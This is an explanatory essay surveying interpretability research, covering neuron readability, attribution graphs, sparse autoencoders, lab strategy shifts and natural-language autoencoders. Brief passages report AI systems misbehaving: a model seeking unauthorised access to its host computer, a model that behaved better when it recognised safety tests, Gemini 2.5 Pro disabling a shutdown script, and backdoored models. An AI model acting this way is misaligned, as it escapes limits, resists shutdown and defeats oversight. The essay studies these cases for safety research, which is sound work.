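Another concern is the assumption that each direction has one meaning. If it did, adding more of the "French" direction to a model's activations should make its output more French. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he added it. He also found pairs of directions that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for directions with these effects, so they may be rare in ordinary use, but they show that a direction's label can be right at one strength and wrong at another.

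### A second look at the car and the dogs

Two results from 2023 show why researchers were willing to accept these complications. Bricken and colleagues scored neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

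Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the field misread its best evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models make sense.

Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in InceptionV1 in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog-detecting neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and Olah concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

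For this to be superposition, something later in the network has to read the pattern. Cammarata found that nothing does, and he now explains the connections as ordinary generalisation and composition. He knows of no second published circuit of the kind superposition requires. He also has a simpler explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. He believes it detects a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

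Reinterpreting two examples can't show what most neurons do, but Cammarata also ran an experiment. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer to be easily interpretable.

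This is strong evidence that the original mess was avoidable, because the network had no more neurons than before and learned from the same photographs. Cammarata then trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. If a shortage of neurons leads to superposition, the smallest networks should have combined unrelated things the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

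The result covers only one family of image classifiers. A person's judgement that a neuron is easy to interpret is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The result shows that superposition was a poor explanation for this network, not that superposition never happens.

### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls "recursive generalization". As training continues, a neuron that detects one thing also comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

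Someone who saw only the finished neuron might find "iy" and "do it yourself" completely unrelated until they learned the step that connects them. Explaining such a neuron doesn't require an alien concept, but it has no neat definition. The shortest accurate description may be a list of its uses and how each led to the next.

The same process seems to occur in networks that are still hard to read. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were messy again. He followed the least readable neurons he could find through training and saw their responses spread to related things rather than combine things at random.

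Cammarata gives estimates for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He counts each neuron as two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

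### How a threshold changes the count

The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, tools and standards for what counts as interpretable. Even within a single model, the percentage depends on several decisions, as Cammarata acknowledges.

How many things a neuron appears to represent depends partly on how weak an activation researchers choose to ignore. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the *Titanic*, 4 for other voyages and 1 for steam engines. If researchers ignore activations below 5, the neuron appears to represent only the *Titanic*. Lowering the threshold to 2 adds other voyages, and lowering it to 0.5 adds steam engines.

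Another choice is whether to set the threshold for activations by strength or by rank. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to one word in every 10,000. If researchers examine the top 1% of its activations, they will look at 100 words in every 10,000, and the neuron will respond only weakly to 99 of them. It will seem far less focused than if they had examined only activations at least half as strong as the maximum.

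Researchers also have to decide what counts as one concept. An idiom and its translation into another language could be one concept or two. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to explain neurons. It may separate one neuron's responses into clusters, such as words about causes and words used as prepositions, and explain each cluster separately. If researchers divide concepts more finely, more neurons will appear to respond to several concepts.

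The measuring tool can also make a neuron appear to respond to unrelated things. Some passages that activated the *Titanic* neuron seemed to have nothing to do with ships, but the next word was often "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the words that came before. Cammarata therefore warns against treating the 90% as a precise score. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more than how many there are.

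A better test is whether a description lets someone predict what the neuron will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, applied this test to another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time.

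Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "ships" would separate the *Titanic* from most of it. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the procedure could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The short descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what strong activations do, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

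### A hundred neurons for a verb

Describing what activates a neuron doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the correct verb is "does" rather than "do", because the subject is "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is closer.

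They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice and kept only the highest-ranked ones working. They fixed each of the others at its average activation. Two measures then showed how much of the behaviour the circuit accounted for:

faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with no neurons working) / (score of the full model − score with no neurons working)

completeness = (score of the model without the circuit − score with no neurons working) / (score of the full model − score with no neurons working)

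The score measures how strongly the model's output favors the correct verb. Suppose it is 5 for the full model, 0 with no neurons working, 4.5 for the circuit alone and 0.5 for the model without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model could not produce any of the preference for the correct verb without it.

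About 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and with about 200, both measures were nearly perfect. The circuits were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they measured each layer's output, where the contributions of all the layer's neurons are already mixed. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before this mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap.

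The sentences came from four simple templates, with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it, and the model only had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The circuits also leave out attention, which has to carry information about the subject to the verb's position. But Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that represent the state when the model goes from a city to the capital of its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer.

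### What a neuron adds

The effect of a neuron may be easier to describe than the list of things that activate it. A neuron in a language model adds the same list of numbers, w, to the model's running total every time, multiplied by its activation a:

contribution = a × w

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add. It translated these contributions into words using the Jacobian lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

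One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron would be a good example of polysemanticity if judged only by what activates it. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This only partly answers the older objection. The neuron for "John" does one thing, but to know why it does so in a particular case, a researcher still has to find which earlier parts of the model activated it.

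Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections to studying neurons. The first was that each layer might represent a concept differently, so researchers would have to learn a new code for every layer. But when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Researchers do usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact. An explanation of how a model represents a fact may therefore be long without using concepts that people lack.

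Shone and Dunlap (2026) put these findings to practical use in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

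Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere. Neurons add their outputs to a running total called the *residual stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B, this stream has only 4,096 numbers at each word, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons writing to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much interference. If she is right, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for separating features in the residual stream, even though the neurons would not need them.

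### Words without a plot

Several critics object that naming neurons has not explained any of a model's complex behavior. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. In the same report, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

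There is no agreed way to measure a percentage like Hilton's, but that figure doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%. A person could know what nearly every word in a novel means and still not be able to follow the plot. Similarly, explaining a model's behaviour also requires knowing which neurons matter on that occasion, what activated them and how their effects combine.

The number of neurons involved makes this difficult. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied raised the model's average penalty by only 2.9%. This suggests that a researcher could ignore most neurons at any moment. However, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. To stay within the same 2.9% increase, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its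 neurons for each token, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000.

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions for a single token would total nearly three million words. Nobody could take in all of them, though any one would be easy to understand. A particular behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as verb agreement does, because most of the 286,000 are probably being used for other things. Nobody has shown how small the circuits are for behaviours such as planning a long program or deceiving a user.

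The model that Tigges and colleagues studied may also make neurons look unusually selective. It is a *mixture of experts*, which divides its neurons into groups and sends each token to only a few groups. A neuron can seem selective because the model has already sorted the tokens that reach it. inneratom-ai found signs of this in two other models but had not yet checked the one from the Goodfire study. The 92.2% figure also leaves out a group of neurons that is active for every token. With that group included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

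Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), proposes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. If someone asks about the *Titanic* and the *Titanic* neuron activates, a researcher learns almost nothing new. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for intermediate steps are more informative, because a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas never mentions Texas. testingthewaters wants similar tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. Familiar labels may work best on ordinary text.

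Some of the unexplained neurons could still represent concepts foreign to people. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles, of which the unexplained 2% to 4% amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000. Cammarata's audits were preliminary, so many of these poles may have ordinary explanations that the tools missed. A foreign concept could also be a pattern across many neurons that are each easy to name, and a survey of single neurons would miss it.

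## How much of a large model's behaviour has been explained

To explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to trace which features affected which others. The best-known attempt to do this in a commercial model is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model.

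### Attribution graphs

Their main tool is the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that contributed to one word of output and how strongly they affected each other. The features come from a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained to stand in for the model's neurons (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it predicts the output of a layer of neurons from that layer's input, using only a few active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every later one. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

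On a given prompt, the strength of each connection in the graph is

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

and the effects on t add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2.4 from a "Texas" feature, 1.0 from a feature for saying a capital city and −0.4 from everything else. Its input is 3.0, and most of that came from "Texas".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the least influential features. Typically a tenth of the features remain, and they explain a fifth less of the model's behaviour than the full set. That often still leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

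The graph describes the stand-in network, so the researchers have to test it on the real model. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included a group of "Texas" features. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these and activated "California" features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if the model did not use the "Texas" features.

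### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same addition features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do addition through a separate process. A model's account of its own method may therefore be a poor guide to its computations.

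Few people would add this way on paper, but every step is easy to state. People also estimate roughly and memorise single-digit sums. The circuit differs from the usual human procedure without using any concept that people lack.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. They do not know how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

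Other researchers have described addition in language models differently. Lindsey and colleagues mention one team that found a "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules that each favour certain answers, and another that found the Clock algorithm operating on numbers arranged along a helix. These accounts may be compatible, since the studies used different models and looked at different parts of the process. But two-digit addition is one of the simplest things a language model does, and researchers still have several partial explanations of it and no complete one.

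### Planning a rhyme

Attribution graphs have also revealed steps that can't be seen in the output. Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for a word they had chosen, and the line ended in that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder missed the features.

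In another test, Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. However, the replacement features had to be six times as active as normal, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

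### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The share of the model's behaviour they explained is much smaller, because they mostly chose short prompts and even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The transcoder also leaves things out. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neurons in a smaller research model with transcoder features, then compared the most likely next word in the two versions. The versions agreed about half the time when the original had predicted the word correctly but without great confidence. To make a graph match the original model on a particular prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features missed but which nobody can interpret. Even an exact match on one prompt does not guarantee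 that the transcoder and the model work in the same way.

Attention is a more serious gap. The graphs copy the original model's attention, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. When Haiku computed the opposite of "small", the features for "opposite" seemed to work mainly by changing where the model attended, and the graph did not include this step.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers. Almost every prompt involved several mechanisms working in parallel. When Haiku named Michael Jordan's sport, one path led from Jordan to basketball, while another promoted sports in general because the question contained the word "sport". In the question about Dallas, the model used the step through Texas but also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". Beckmann and Queloz (2025),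 in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such structures are analogous to the kind of human understanding that consists in seeing connections, though they regard the many parallel mechanisms as a difference from human thought.

A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and each graph explains a single token. At one hour per graph, explaining a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 hours. Many tokens are too predictable to be worth the effort, but current models often write thousands of tokens and use other software before they finish a task.

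Newer methods make some steps easier to find. The neuron circuits for verb agreement and state capitals can be found without a transcoder. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field, describes experiments with the Jacobian lens in which researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The concept "France" appeared inside the model although neither the question nor the answer mentioned it, and when the researchers replaced it with "China", the answer changed to match. The lens finds an intermediate step quickly, but it does not explain how the model got from the Eiffel Tower to France, or from France to the euro.

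### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

A readable explanation can also be wrong. The false discovery about film reviews in an untrained BERT model was one of many, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for most of the field's main methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a network's output, can look just as convincing after researchers randomise the network's weights. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. They have also extracted circuits from random networks, and have used a method called causal abstraction to match such networks to algorithms they never learned.

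An autoencoder can find meaningful features in a random network partly because the network still receives meaningful input. It turns the word "Paris" into the same starting numbers every time, so the autoencoder may find a feature that is active only for "Paris". The feature is real, but its meaning comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Another problem is that flexible methods can find a match for almost any hypothesis if they have enough possibilities to search.

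*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network. Suppose a classifier can tell from a trained model's activations whether a sentence is a question, and is right 80% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the classifier reaches 72% on a randomised copy, training accounts for only eight of the 30 percentage points above chance. Researchers can also randomise one block of layers at a time, or use a partly trained copy, to narrow down where and when the information appeared.

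These results weaken the convergence reading when its only evidence is that researchers found something they could label. They matter much less for evidence from experiments that change a model's output in a predicted way. A random network hasn't learned that Sacramento is California's capital, so no change to its "Texas" features would reliably make it answer "Sacramento".

### What sparse autoencoders were good for

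Another way to check an explanation is to use it for something. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers at Google DeepMind lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on them. The field had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations using few features. The DeepMind team found it hard to interpret a better score because nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be before it was useful.

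Researchers learned more from practical tests of autoencoders. If autoencoder features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should work well on unfamiliar data, but these classifiers mostly did not. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from models. One study found that they detected personal information better than other methods did, except in English-only text.

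Sparse autoencoders were most useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they helped researchers discover that models have features that indicate whether they recognise a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to study, the DeepMind team recommends collecting examples of it and using a simpler method.

A feature's name can also mislead someone who tries to act on it. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study cases in which its model Mythos tried to gain unauthorised access to the computer it was running on. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attempts. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, the model became more aggressive. The features seem to have helped restrain it, since a model has to recognise a risk to avoid it. Their labels were accurate but didn't show what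 the features did here.

### Why Google DeepMind changed course

DeepMind's interpretability team had once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it would instead work on specific safety problems and measure its progress on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability research was probably dead.

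Their reasons are partly technical. Features overlap within and across layers. Autoencoders leave errors, and making them larger has not eliminated these. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which hides what the first part did. Models also increasingly solve problems by writing long chains of reasoning and using tools, so an explanation has to cover many more steps. Networks designed to be readable remain too expensive at the scale of leading models.

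The DeepMind team had also seen how much researchers could do with partial understanding. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misbehaviour in the company's safety tests dropped to 0%, and the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this from its activations during the tests, which made it less aware of being tested. It then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not work better than this simple method. The subtraction might have caused some of the misbehaviour directly, although the DeepMind team doubts that it did.

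In another case, researchers explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which showed confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

The DeepMind team believes that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. In their view, interpretability research has succeeded with the legible part and made little progress on the rest. If this is right, much of a network is illegible because a full account would be too long, though each rule could still be easy to understand on its own.

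Anthropic's team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now mostly does research that could help with safety within 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is urgency. Without writing out its reasoning, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models could, so people may learn less from reading what a model writes.

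These decisions are evidence that complete explanations will not arrive soon, and they were made by people who had good reason to hope otherwise. They are weaker evidence that complete explanations are impossible, because both teams based their decisions partly on how quickly AI is advancing, and the DeepMind team accepts that reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

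Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued several months earlier that the goal itself was a mistake. Their AI Frontiers essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), describes neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and the behaviour of the whole is hard to predict from any one part. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every air molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

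Their main argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that does the same thing. A simplified explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

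Like the Complexity Gap Theorem, this counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but not against short explanations of particular behaviours. Most of a model's weights may store facts and special cases that are irrelevant to a given behaviour. For example, an account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59 fits in a paragraph and doesn't need to cover how the model handles French grammar.

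Meteorologists understand storms quite well through concepts such as pressure and humidity, so the comparison with weather is also less pessimistic than it sounds. Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do something similar by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They object to explanations built up from small parts, but their objection gives no reason to think the larger patterns are beyond human comprehension.

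Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that interpretability has a poor record, and call the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". In one project on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers spent months finding a group of components for a single task, and the components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts disagrees in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points to a 2013 method that helped its inventors build a leading image classifier, and to later findings about transformers that led to better network designs. His examples show that partial explanations can be useful, but researchers could still be far from complete ones.

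### The case for aiming higher

Four days after the DeepMind team announced its change of course, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program as it runs, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from present models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

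He sees steady progress towards smaller circuits. In 2022, a well-known circuit for a simple language task included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the neurons. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of similar complexity. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits, whereas the 2022 team studied an ordinary model.

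A demanding test of an explanation is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanation and see whether the model still performs as well. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Goodfire's test of its neuron descriptions was a much easier version of the replacement test, since it covered one neuron at a time and only its strong activations.

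A reader who commented on Gao's essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a capable model contains much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. The commenter argues that even answering a single question with certainty would require those details, since one would have to rule out a hidden mechanism anywhere else in the model that could change the answer. This is a strong argument that we can't be certain. But people rarely have that kind of certainty about anything complicated, and engineers still understand aeroplanes well enough to predict how they will fly.

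*The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a different objection to the practical approach. It warns that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, even if nobody understands the model any better. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, for example, researchers changed the model's behaviour in a useful way but learned little about how the model recognises a test.

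### Yudkowsky's 2006 test

Eliezer Yudkowsky posted a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money, to check whether interpretability has found anything really new. The question begins "By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern". The answer is "yes" if someone has by then found a pattern in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides the answer himself. On 9 May 2026, the market probability of "yes" was 26%.

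Yudkowsky's test requires an insight into the abilities that set language models apart from older AI, such as holding a realistic conversation or inventing a good joke. Researchers had found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's city and changed it from Paris to Rome, but this would not count because programmers could already represent such a fact decades ago. Nor would finding a map-like representation of places, or any statistical or biologically inspired algorithm known by 2006.

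Most discoveries from attribution graphs fail this test. Psychologists had distinguished rough estimates from exact arithmetic before 2006. Programs in the 1970s reasoned backwards from a goal, as Haiku does when it writes towards a rhyme. The Clock algorithm is an unexpected way to add, but it uses old mathematics for a task computers could always do.

*Induction heads* are a better candidate. These parts of a transformer look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They help models pick up patterns from a prompt without further training, an ability characteristic of modern language models. But finding a match and copying what followed it is a simple procedure that a researcher in 2006 would have recognised immediately.

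The strongest candidate may be the "mental workspace" that Anthropic reported in Claude, which holds concepts that don't appear in the model's output. The Eiffel Tower experiment shows it in use. The workspace supports a kind of silent, multi-step reasoning, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind than a stored fact is. However, Anthropic's researchers describe it as a *global workspace*, an idea from a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. To pass the test, they would have to show that Claude's version works in some important way that the theory did not predict.

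Failure to explain a large model's behaviour would fit the convergence reading if language models owe their abilities to familiar operations combined in enormous numbers, and the alien-structure reading if they depend on new patterns that people cannot recognise. It could also mean that the tools are still too weak, or that researchers label what they find with concepts they already have. The global workspace may be an example of such labelling, since researchers took the pattern's name from an existing theory and may have had an incentive to overlook whatever did not fit.

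A "yes" would be more informative than a "no". If someone found a new pattern and explained it well enough to convince Yudkowsky, the pattern would have been foreign to human science but not beyond human understanding. Researchers would then have to look for it in other models to find out whether it was a common feature of intelligence or peculiar to one network. A "no" would not show that a model contains a structure researchers can alter but not describe, which is the evidence Pierucci and colleagues look for.

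## Translating a model's internal states into words

Researchers chose names such as "Texas" and "global workspace" for patterns they found inside Claude, and others might have chosen different names. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method in which one language model describes activations in words and a second tests whether the descriptions contain the information in the activations.

### From numbers to text and back

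Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they study. The verbalizer receives an activation, the list of numbers that the original model computed at one layer for one token, and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and learns to recover the numbers. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers reward the verbalizer according to how closely the recovered numbers match the originals.

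They measure success by

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean)

Suppose each activation were a single number, and four texts produced 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5. If the reconstructor returned 4, 5, 7 and 8, its squared errors would be 4, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1.5. The score is then 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that always returned the mean, 5, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

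The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the first 0.3 to 0.4 came from a preliminary stage. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so in this stage the researchers taught it to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the original text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.

The descriptions have helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer in the original language.

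Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one test, the instructions to Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. Odd answers became much more common, and a random change had less effect. The edit did not mention any particular number, so it cannot have worked by supplying the answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

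### What a score of 0.7 leaves out

At a score of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance. Some of the missing variance could involve concepts that English cannot express, but there are more ordinary explanations. A description of fewer than 500 tokens can leave out detail from an activation with thousands of numbers. If a model represented a temperature of 23.4 degrees and the description was "a warm afternoon", the exact temperature would be missing, although everyone understands temperature. Some of the variance may also be noise that the model never uses, and the reconstructor may decode a good description poorly. Scores were still rising slowly with more training, so training for longer might have closed part of the gap.

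Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the possibility that some information is "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a backdoor, meaning that someone has secretly trained it to misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger. The model may be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, so people may easily understand something the model cannot put into words.

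A high score also doesn't show that a description is true. If the verbalizer always wrote "dog" for cats, and the reconstructor learned to decode "dog" as "cat", it would recover the numbers perfectly from a false description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But that depended on the preliminary stage. In some early runs without it, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising.

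Even readable descriptions contain many false details. One description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle the passage did not name. Such mistakes can still help the reconstructor because they point to the right country and period. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while the scores improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once.

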